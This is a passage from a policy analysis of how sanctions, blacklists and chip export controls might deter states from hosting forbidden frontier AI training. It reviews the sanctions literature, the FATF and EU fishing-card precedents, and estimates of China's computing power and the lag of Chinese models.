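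Refusing future deliveries also comes too late to stop a host that already has the chips, because a developer with enough of them can finish a frontier run in 90 days and take the model home before the hardware is out of date. The members could respond by keeping the tariff in place for longer. If five countries kept it for three years after a single year of hosting, the expected loss would be $4.5 billion even if all the chips were replaced, and the host would refuse to take the developer. But a host already under a three-year tariff would have less reason to turn away the next customer.

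The table assumes that members penalise hosting. Nordhaus's tariff instead penalises staying outside the club, and membership is public, so the chance of detection, q, is effectively 1. On the same figures, the country would do better in seven of the nine cases by joining and giving up hosting. But if it stays outside, it is already paying the tariff and going without the chips, so it loses nothing more by hosting. If it joins but hosts in secret, members again have a one-in-two chance of catching it. A training club would probably need a mild penalty for staying out and a much heavier one for hosting, with an exemption like Montreal's for outsiders that let inspectors in.

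### What a wrong accusation costs

Members may also penalise a country that hosted nothing. If the chance of that is *f*, the country could lose L even if it refuses, and the condition becomes

(q − f) × L > R

In the strongest case in the table, with nine countries and no outside chips, L is $9.4 billion. If an innocent country has a one-in-five chance of being penalised, refusing to host saves it only 0.3 × $9.4 billion, or $2.8 billion, so it would rather host. Mistaken penalties therefore weaken the deterrent as well as harming innocent countries.

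Such mistakes are easy to imagine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls assume someone can check how buyers use chips and detect diversion through third countries or the cloud, but provide no way to do either. Technical work on this continues. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, classifies ways to track chips and inspect sites, but it assesses only their technical feasibility, not whether states would tolerate them.

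In the Berkeley draft, an accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, and it must open a suspected site within 24 hours if the council orders an inspection. These short deadlines make sense if a training run might finish in weeks. But the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. If a hospital group trained an oversized medical model without permission, members could treat it as having tried to build something able to destroy humanity. The dispute procedure is open only to members, so a host state outside the treaty would have no right to use it.

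In Trager and colleagues' design, the whole jurisdiction loses its certificate. That gives a government a strong reason to supervise its data centres, but if the inspectors are wrong, furniture makers and software companies are penalised along with the operator.

### When the model is worth more than the trade

All these figures assume that the host earns an ordinary rent. If nobody else may train a frontier model, the one developer that does could become extremely valuable, and it could share some of that value with its host. If it offered $20 billion and q were one half, the members would have to threaten a loss of more than $40 billion, a fifth of the invented country's exports. A low tariff would not come close to causing that loss. A near-total embargo might, but it would also cost the members a great deal, and some would look for reasons not to take part.

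If the host's government wants the model for itself and expects it to bring military dominance, trade losses may not matter to it. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft lets a member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council come first. A member can act alone, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

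The draft bases such a strike on the right of self-defence, but Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and a training run isn't one. Members could promise each other not to treat a strike as aggression, but they couldn't make that promise on behalf of the country they bombed. A mistaken strike would also be much worse than a mistaken tariff. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

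How large a penalty the members need also depends on how dangerous the host thinks the training is. Suppose the invented country produces $400 billion a year. If its government thought a forbidden run had a 1% chance of wiping out a year's output, it would expect to lose $4 billion and would turn down the $3 billion even without the threat of a penalty. It might still accept if it thought the developer would go to another host, since refusing would then cost it the rent without reducing the danger. A government that put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would expect to lose only $40 million, and would refuse only if it feared the penalty.

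## How often do sanctions and blacklists change what states do?

Governments often hold out well after a penalty starts to cost them more than they stand to gain. Estimates of how often sanctions change a state's policy range from about 4% to 56%, largely because researchers count in different ways. The cases they study involve wars, coups, nuclear weapons, human rights and trade, so the estimates are only a rough guide to what American pressure on host states can achieve today, or what penalties under an international limit on frontier training could achieve later.

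### A third of the time, or almost never?

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. They gave each case two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and multiplied them:

success score = policy result × contribution of the sanctions

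*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* multiplies two marks, each out of 4, and counts a case as a success if the product is 9 or more. A success therefore needs at least a 3 on both marks. A 3 for the policy result means that the sanctioning state achieved only part of its aim. The book counts some cases more than once because they had several goals or phases. Of the resulting 204 cases, 70 were successes, or 34%.

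In the article *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reexamined the 40 of 115 cases that the book's previous edition had counted as successes. He credited sanctions only if the target met a significant part of the demands, if the sanctions were threatened or imposed before the target conceded, and if nothing else explained the concession better. Five cases met all three conditions. He attributed 18 outcomes to force, found no real concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes and could not decide on three. For example, the previous edition had counted India's economic pressure on Hyderabad in 1948 as a success, but Indian troops conquered the state in four days.

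Five out of 115 is about 4%. But Pape rechecked only the successes, so his review could only lower the rate. Some of his judgements are also debatable. He thinks Britain and France gave in over Suez in 1956 because the Soviet Union threatened them with nuclear attack, whereas many historians put more weight on America's refusal to support the pound. Elliott, who co-wrote the book, defended it in the same journal, and Pape answered her in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

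The two sides were partly answering different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions work without force, while Hufbauer and colleagues also count sanctions that helped a military campaign as successes. Pape's question is more relevant to Malaysia and Thailand today, because Washington is not threatening them with force. The broader count would be more relevant under a treaty like the Berkeley draft, which lets members bomb a data centre if sanctions fail.

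### Threats that were enough

If a target gives in to a threat, the other side doesn't have to impose the sanction, so a list of imposed sanctions leaves out that success. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) therefore covers 1,412 cases in which a state threatened or imposed sanctions. In 567 of them, the state only made a threat.

Their data give six different success rates, depending on what counts as success and whether the total includes cases that were still running or had no clear outcome:

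| What counts as success | All 1,412 cases | The 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, at least partly | 27% | 38% |
| The sanctioning state came out ahead, in the coders' judgement | 32% | 44% |
| The target gave in or the two sides settled | 41% | 56% |

On the broadest definition of success, 262 of the 576 successes came before any sanction took effect. The success rate was 46% in cases that stopped at a threat and 37% in cases where sanctions followed. Targets that are more willing to give in tend to do so early, so sanctions mostly fall on those that are less willing. Imposed sanctions can therefore have a poor record even if threats have a better one. However, nearly half of the 1,412 cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape would exclude.

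Some cases never enter the data. American law threatens sanctions against any country that tests a nuclear weapon or sponsors terrorism. Morgan and colleagues leave out countries that never did either, since counting them all as successes would greatly exaggerate the power of threats. But this also excludes the few that held back because of the law. The researchers also found their cases through newspapers and news archives, so they would have missed threats made and obeyed in private. If Washington privately threatened Thailand, and the Thai government quietly told its operators to turn away Chinese developers, that success might never be recorded.

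The largest collection, the Global Sanctions Data Base, leaves out sanctions that were only threatened. It also leaves out unofficial boycotts, which Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, say China has often used. The latest release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, according to Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*. They rate each aim of each case as a total success, a partial success, a negotiated settlement, a failure or ongoing. Any single success rate therefore depends on how one counts settlements and ongoing cases. The treatment of ongoing cases matters a great deal for recent years, because the number of active sanctions grew by more than 20% a year from 2021 to 2023 while governments lifted very few.

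### When do sanctions tend to work?

Sanctions work more often when the demand is small. In Hufbauer and colleagues' count, they worked in 51% of cases with a modest aim, such as freeing a political prisoner. The rate was about 30% when the aim was to change a regime, weaken a rival's army or reverse another major policy, and 21% when it was to stop a minor military adventure. Sanctions also worked in 46% of cases where the two countries had been on cordial terms, compared with 19% where they had been hostile.

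Other averages from the same cases are less clear-cut:

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the target, as a share of its national product | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of the target's trade that was with the sanctioning state | 33% | 29% |
| Cooperation from other countries, on a scale of 1 to 4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Cases in which another country helped the target | 11% | 23% |
| Length of the sanctions | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

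Sanctions usually end when they succeed, so the last row doesn't show that short sanctions work better. The difference in trade dependence is small and seldom statistically significant. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed data from an earlier edition and found that most of the supposed conditions for success were not significant either. The conditions are better treated as patterns to look out for than as rules.

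Studies disagree on whether sanctions work better when countries impose them jointly. Morgan and colleagues found that the target gave in to 51% of joint sanctions and 31% of sanctions by one country, whereas successes and failures in Hufbauer and colleagues' cases had the same average level of cooperation. The disagreement may be partly because governments look for allies when the task is hard. Among Hufbauer and colleagues' cases that sought a major policy change, other than changing the regime or weakening the military, the average cooperation score was 2.5 in the successes and 1.8 in the failures. Allies also help if they would otherwise sell the target what the sanctions cut off.

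A target also needs to believe that the sanctions will end if it complies, because otherwise it gains nothing by complying. The evidence for this comes mostly from individual cases. Hufbauer and colleagues give the example of Libya, which handed over the suspects in the bombing of a Pan Am airliner and later surrendered its weapons programmes, with the lifting of sanctions as the reward.

By these standards, American pressure on Malaysia or Thailand has a fairly good chance of working. Relations are friendly, the demand for customer checks and shared records is modest, and local operators depend on American chips. The promise of relief is weaker, because the Thai government can't tell from the factors BIS weighs in each licence application what would end the licence requirement. A state that wanted a frontier model for its own army would be much harder to move, under American rules or an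 international limit, because it would have to give up something it considered vital to its security.

### Do secondary sanctions change other countries' trade?

Hufbauer and colleagues were pessimistic about penalties on third countries, writing in 2007 that American attempts to force allies to cut ties with Iran had never been effective. Five years later a new American law threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to roughly 1.1 million in 2013, although a European embargo caused part of the fall.

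Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions imposed on Russia in 2022 and 2023 cut its trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24%, relative to its trade with others. Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey rose by more than ordinary diversion would explain, which suggests that trading with Russia had become cheaper or easier for them. But the figures stop at the end of 2023, so they mostly describe what third countries did before 22 December that year, when President Biden signed the order threatening foreign banks that served Russia's war industry.

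At first, several Chinese and Turkish banks delayed or refused Russian payments. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024, compared with a year earlier, and China's fell by about 16% in March. Much of this trade had nothing to do with weapons, but a bank that could lose its access to dollars had little reason to examine each payment closely. Then traders found smaller banks and middlemen, and China's exports to Russia in 2024 were about 4% higher than in 2023.

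The timing and the banks' behaviour make the order the most likely cause of the sudden drop, though these before-and-after comparisons don't isolate its effect. The comparisons suggest that secondary sanctions can change what companies do within weeks, even if their governments object, and that the effect wears off when someone finds another way to pay.

### The money-laundering grey list

Two existing lists are closer to the case of states that host AI training, because they penalise countries for what they let private parties do on their territory or under their flag.

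The first belongs to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has 40 recommendations, such as making banks identify their customers. Teams of experts from other countries assess how well each country's laws follow the recommendations and whether they work in practice. A country that does badly enough normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF can put it on its grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". Since 2024 the FATF has given priority to richer countries and those with large financial sectors. A list of AI hosts could similarly ignore countries without large data centres.

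A listed country agrees to an action plan with deadlines. To get off the list, it has to complete all or nearly all of the plan, and FATF inspectors then visit to check that the reforms are real and likely to last. About three quarters of the countries the FATF has publicly listed have since come off. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024.

The FATF doesn't ask its members to restrict business with grey-listed countries. Banks and investors do so on their own because they see more risk and more paperwork. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, International Monetary Fund, 2021) uses data on 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimates that listing cuts capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For the invented host with an output of $400 billion, that would be about $30 billion, more than three times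 its largest yearly loss from the training club's tariff and chip ban.

The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a country that receives $30 billion less foreign capital doesn't become $30 billion poorer. The estimate may also be too high if investors were already leaving because of the weaknesses that led to the listing. Other evidence suggests smaller effects. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) studied international payment messages and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent as many as before. Foreign direct investment in the Emirates rose while it was on the grey list.

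Grey-listing seems to change laws. Morse (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing. It is much less certain that the new laws reduced money laundering, because nobody can measure how much money is laundered.

### Yellow and red cards for fishing

The European Union has a harsher system for countries that fail to stop illegal fishing. Under a regulation in force since 2010, the European Commission first talks to the government privately. If that fails, it issues a yellow card, a public warning that doesn't restrict trade. The country has at least six months to respond. The Commission withdraws the card if the country reforms and otherwise issues a red card, which requires EU countries to refuse fish caught by that country's vessels.

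Thailand, one of the world's largest seafood exporters, received a yellow card on 21 April 2015. The EU had bought about €640 million of Thai fish products the year before. The Thai government had no reliable records of the country's fishing fleet, and its main fisheries law dated from 1947.

The government replaced the law within seven months and raised the maximum fine to 30 million baht, then about $840,000. It required larger vessels to carry satellite trackers and set up centres to inspect them whenever they left or entered port. The Commission never had to ban any fish, and it withdrew the card on 8 January 2019 after nearly four years of reforms.

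The card probably explains much of the reforms' speed, since the first ones came so soon after it and closely followed the Commission's demands. But Thailand was also under pressure from journalists, who had exposed slavery on its fishing boats, and from the United States, which in 2014 had put it in the lowest category of its annual report on human trafficking. Its military government could also issue decrees without waiting for parliament. After the country returned to elected government, fishing companies campaigned against the stricter rules, and in December 2024 the lower house voted to loosen some of them.

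Cambodia, by contrast, received a red card in March 2014 and was still on the list more than ten years later. It sold little fish to Europe, so it had much less to lose than Thailand.

### What carries over to AI training

A government or treaty body could copy the most useful part of both lists, a public warning with specific demands and a known way to get off the list. It could ask a host state to make operators identify large customers, keep records of their computing use and admit inspectors. A willing government can meet these modest demands. Under an international limit, the treaty's inspectors could decide when a host had met them. In the current American system, the government that wants to hold back China's developers would also judge whether a host had complied, and the host might reasonably wonder whether reform would be enough.

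The threat of losing chips is stronger than Europe's threat to Thailand because there are few chip suppliers. A Thai exporter that lost its European customers could offer its shrimp to Japan or the United States, but a data centre refused Nvidia's chips has few good alternatives as long as Chinese manufacturers can't supply enough of their own. However, one government can drop a chip restriction overnight as part of a trade deal, while thousands of banks react to the grey list separately. A host that expects a trade deal may wait for it instead of complying.

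Both lists work slowly. Thailand had its yellow card for 1,358 days, enough time for fifteen consecutive 90-day training runs. A list of hosts might improve supervision over several years, but stopping a run already under way would require faster powers, such as a right to order the operator to shut it down.

Forbidden training would also be harder to see than illegal fishing. A trawler is visible at sea and has to land its catch, and importers can demand a certificate for every shipment. A finished model carries no reliable record of where its developer trained it. Money laundering is a closer comparison, and researchers have tested the safeguards against it without seeing the crime itself. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for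 proper identification, and firms in tax havens followed the rules more closely than firms in rich countries did. Inspectors could similarly pose as a restricted developer and try to rent 1,000 chips.

Such a test would reveal careless operators, but not one secretly working with a particular developer. This matters less for the American controls, which can still slow Chinese developers even if a few customers get through. A limit meant to prevent even one dangerous model could fail even if the list led nine out of ten hosts to comply.

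## Has restricting computing power slowed the developers it targets?

American chip controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but it is much harder to say how far they have delayed Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though nobody can observe what the gap would have been without the controls. The newest control, on rented chips, took effect only in November 2026. All the evidence comes from American attempts to hold back a rival, because there is no international limit on frontier training.

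### Where China's computing power comes from

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of computing. The most widely quoted totals for China come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. IFP counts Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips abroad that Chinese companies rent and use remotely. ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying the South China Morning Post, gives the totals as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including 1 million rented, and 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented. American designs would make up about 65% of the 2027 total. Smuggling would supply 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

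These figures give a rough breakdown of what IFP expected for the end of 2027, before BIS issued the Remote Access Rule:

| Source | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 32% | 2.8 million |
| Smuggled | 7% | 0.6 million |
| American designs bought legally | 26% | 2.3 million |
| Chinese designs | 35% | 3.1 million |

The last two rows come from subtraction, and assume that all the rented and smuggled chips are American designs.

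News reports give the rented share as 23%, 24% or a quarter for 2026, and as 31%, 32% or a third for 2027, mostly because of rounding. The reports differ more on how much of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia. iG says three quarters of the data centres are there, while the investment bank Natixis says about two thirds of the demand is, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. The underlying figures are 505.8 megawatts out of 794.2, or 64%, so Natixis is right about capacity and three quarters could only be right as a count of sites.

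IFP acknowledges that rented capacity is hard to measure. Operators rarely disclose their customers or how much each one uses, and Chinese companies also disclose very little.

Other estimates show how uncertain the totals are. In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added up chips by source and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article started from demand. It estimated that serving Chinese users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Because chips in service are not always busy, it divided by 55% to get 431,000, then added 128,000 for training to reach about 558,000. Finally, it assumed that only 20% of all China's chips are working at any moment, which also gives 2.8 million.

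The two authors didn't compare numbers until they had finished, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the second author considered anything from 10% to 30% reasonable for that last assumption. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

ChinaTalk has since changed its model, lowering its estimate of rented chips' share of China's computing power from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November. But ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. It estimates that these rented chips amount to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to IFP's figure for all rented chips. ChinaTalk and IFP therefore agree more closely on how much computing power Chinese companies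 rent than on how much they have in total.

### How many chips are smuggled?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power at the time. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI adds more because much smuggling goes undetected.

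A third looks very different from IFP's 7%, but the dates matter. Seven percent of 8.8 million is about 620,000, nearly the same number of H100-equivalents as Epoch AI's median. Smuggling can become a much smaller share of the total without anyone catching the smugglers, if Chinese companies rent and buy many more chips. (IFP's figure still looks low if smuggling continued at its earlier rate after 2025.)

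C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced several routes by which export-restricted Nvidia chips reached Chinese buyers. Chinese universities bought some as part of larger equipment contracts, and traders sent others through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Shell companies were the largest category, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. One Hong Kong trader handled $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, probably because buyers expected the tighter controls that came in April.

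### How BIS loosened one control before tightening another

BIS's switch to case-by-case review in January 2026 made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. A month earlier, the Institute for Progress had argued against such sales in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. The institute calculated that the H200 outperformed anything Chinese companies could make and was almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia could already sell in China in limited numbers.

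The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the policy's cap, half the volume sold in the United States, could allow exports of about 890,000 chips. Since an H200 has the same TPP as an H100, exporting the full quota would nearly replace the 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rented abroad in 2026. In principle, the United States therefore loosened its control on chip exports by nearly as much as it later tightened its control on renting chips abroad.

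It is unclear how much of the quota Chinese companies will use. Beijing discourages them from buying American chips, with a few exceptions. BIS has also been slow or unwilling to approve some sales. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to a House disclosure cited by ChinaTalk.

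Policy before November 2026 was too unsteady to serve as a baseline for the new rule. The United States restricted sales of the H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. A Chinese model released in late 2026 might have benefited from chips bought when sales were allowed, even if its developer has since lost access to chips in Johor.

### First signs since November 2026

On 26 November Reuters reported that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, which had been expected that month, was behind schedule. One source said the new American restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another person, familiar with Moonshot's operations, said the time between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. VOA, which relays both claims, says the second applies only if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power. All of these sources are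 unnamed.

The rule is unlikely to be the only cause of GLM-5.5's delay. A model due in November should have finished most of its training before the rule took effect on 19 November, and existing operators have until 17 February to get a licence. Operators may have cut off Zhipu early, or Zhipu may have held back the release because it lacked chips to serve users. Developers also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons.

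Suppliers have also become cautious, and the evidence for this is more direct. In early November Oracle backed out of leasing 100,000 chips to Tencent, reportedly for five years, because US officials had raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. The newsletter also cites a Financial Times report that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi because of a related change to the rules for chip factories. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of spare data-centre capacity in Asia. If Chinese customers left that capacity empty, the rule is already changing who uses the chips, whether or not it has delayed a model.

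The day after BIS announced the rule, Zhipu's shares fell 6.8% and MiniMax's fell by as much as 6.5%, while those of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. Investors expected the rule to have some effect, but these price movements aren't evidence that it has had one.

Developers that lose capacity in Malaysia may not avoid the rule by moving to Europe. Natixis thinks it could cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland. Renting in the United States would be an easier way to avoid it, because the rule excludes data centres there. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned six months earlier that restricting only foreign sites would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America. If they do, the rule will mostly have changed where they train.

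ChinaTalk measures the rule's likely effect by how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of computing power. If they reach in June the amount they would otherwise have had in March, the delay is three months. The estimate counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would therefore require stopping a little over half of the rented computing power.

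A simple calculation gives a similar figure. IFP forecasts that Chinese computing power will grow 1.9-fold in a year. If Chinese developers lost a third of their frontier-usable chips and the remaining stock grew at that rate, they would need about seven and a half months to recover the loss.

Enforcement will determine whether the rule stops half of the rented computing power. Of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, about 94% is in just three data centres in Johor, so BIS can start with those. IFP estimates that more than a third of rented capacity is outside South-East Asia, so Epoch AI's data probably miss many smaller or less visible tenants. Two of the three Johor sites belong to DayOne, which earns 69% of its revenue from a short-video company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. If BIS accepts that most of the short-video company's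 computing is for recommender systems, which the rule exempts, much of the largest known cluster of Chinese demand could remain.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and other strong Chinese models of 2026 are the main evidence that the controls have had a limited effect. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, and IFP estimates 6.5 months. Tom's Hardware cites Epoch AI's finding that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and says the gap between the two countries may grow to nine months.

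In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. These scores can't be compared directly with those from the summer because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, including some on which Chinese models do worse. The gap also depends on the subject. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models in cyber abilities.

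The measured gap in months also depends on release dates. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually measure the gap by asking when the leading model first reached the follower's current score. Suppose a Chinese company finishes a model in July that matches an American model from January. The gap is six months if the company releases the model at once, but nine months if it waits until October to fix a billing system, even though it is no worse at training models.

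A chip shortage can also hurt a developer in a way that model scores don't measure, by leaving it with enough chips to train a good model but too few to serve the people who want to use it. In 2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that Moonshot had acknowledged how slowly Kimi K2 ran, and that DeepSeek had delayed a model to avoid similar trouble.

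### Did the strong models rely on restricted chips?

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X, according to Business Standard, that six leading models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't let companies export to China. If he is right, these models are poor evidence that Chinese developers can do without American chips. The developers wouldn't necessarily have smuggled the chips, since they could have rented Blackwells abroad, as the White House says Moonshot did in Thailand.

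Developers differ in how much they depend on rented chips. According to Financial Times sources cited in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, Alibaba and ByteDance moved some of their training to Singapore and Malaysia in 2025, while DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled. DePue's claim is about later models, so both accounts could be true, but if DeepSeek trained a model in China on Blackwells, that would suggest the chips were smuggled.

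Anthropic argues in a policy paper that the controls have been very successful and that Chinese developers stay close only through talent, loopholes and copying. Anthropic competes with those developers. Its argument is also hard to test, because the company could cite a wide gap as evidence that the controls work and a narrow one as evidence that China is getting around them.

### Can Huawei's chips fill the gap?

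Huawei can't yet make nearly enough chips. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from American companies. Even assuming that Huawei produces much more than public estimates suggest, the Council on Foreign Relations put Huawei's computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI puts the 2026 figure below 4% and attributes this to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle.

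These percentages compare Huawei with a much larger rival, so they can fall even while Huawei's production rises. Whether Huawei can supply one large training cluster matters more to a Chinese developer. Business Standard reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main chip for training its V5 model in 2027. Huawei has also moved up the release of the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, by nine months to early 2027.

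China already has large computing clusters. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips that has been running in Zhengzhou since July. The cluster could reportedly meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for AI output if it only served users. But serving users is easier than training, where thousands of chips must work together for weeks and a fault in a few can stop the whole run.

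Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the switch could eventually leave China less exposed to foreign controls. If so, the controls could slow Chinese developers now but become much less effective later.

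### Money, copying and computing power

Chinese developers would have less computing power than their American rivals even without export controls, because they have less money. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. By these figures, they got about 16% as much computing power as American companies, instead of the 25% they would have got at equal prices.

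IFP's analysis allows a rough conversion into months. According to Heffernan, it found that the United States' 16-fold advantage in training compute would normally give it a lead of about 13 months, but that copying from American models recovers about half of that. If the lead grows by the same amount each time the advantage doubles, then

lead in months ≈ 13 × log(advantage) ÷ log(16)

A fourfold difference in spending gives a lead of 6.5 months, and a 60% higher price adds 2.2 months. On these figures, the spending gap contributes about three times as much to the lead as the controls do. This comparison probably understates the effect of the controls, because a developer that can't buy chips at any price has less reason to raise money for them. It also omits the limits on how many chips smugglers and operators can supply.

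The effect of copying is uncertain too. If IFP attributes to copying whatever part of the gap computing power doesn't explain, its figure also includes the effects of better training methods and talented staff. The distinction would matter under an international limit on frontier training, because a country with few chips would have no newer frontier models to copy but could still benefit from better methods.

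Several of these causes changed at around the same time in late 2026. Anthropic announced stronger defences against copying in October, BIS restricted rented chips in November, and Huawei's newer chips are due in 2027. Chan expects the blocks on copying to affect smaller updates first, and the limits on rented chips to affect the large training runs behind flagship models. The blocks on copying could therefore explain a delay in November better than the Remote Access Rule, especially if GLM-5.5 is mainly an update of GLM-5.3.

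To separate the causes, researchers would need to know which chips each developer used for each model, how many, where and for how long. They would also need to know when operators cut off particular customers and when American companies blocked suspected copying. Operators' logs, BIS licence decisions and American developers' account records contain much of this, but nearly all of it is confidential. Rental prices are easier to observe. If the price of renting an Nvidia chip fell in Johor and rose in China after February 2027, that would suggest the rule was keeping Chinese customers out.

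Comparing developers could also help identify the cause of a slowdown. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If the rule is slowing Chinese models, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than DeepSeek during 2027. If they all slow down equally, blocks on copying become a more likely cause. So far the best-documented delay is at Zhipu, though from Triolo's account one would expect delays at Moonshot or Alibaba first.

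## Who bears the costs, and how do targeted states respond?

BIS wrote the Remote Access Rule to slow Chinese developers, but some of its first costs fell on companies that don't train models at all. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced the rule, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian data-centre infrastructure companies, fell by nearly 20%, according to Latiff and Kok, in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*. YTL Power, which works with Nvidia, lost nearly 10%. Investors had other bad news to digest, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned five days earlier over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. (Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.)

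### Delayed chips, withheld loans and lost tenants

A data-centre operator in Johor that isn't American-owned now has to wait for a licence for its next chips, so it doesn't know when they will arrive, and its bank doesn't know when the centre will start earning rent. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links.

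The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) cites a banker in Kuala Lumpur who said his institution had put new data-centre deals on hold and the industry might need three to six months to get more clarity. The operators DayOne and Firmus have shelved plans to list their shares, and AirTrunk has postponed raising $1.5 billion. The rule may not explain all of this, since Hendrichs says some Malaysian deals had stalled before BIS announced it.

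Only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centres were operating in November, so more than half still need money, chips or both. Waiting is also becoming more expensive. In October the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that data centres would have to pay for the electricity they had contracted for, even if they did not use it.

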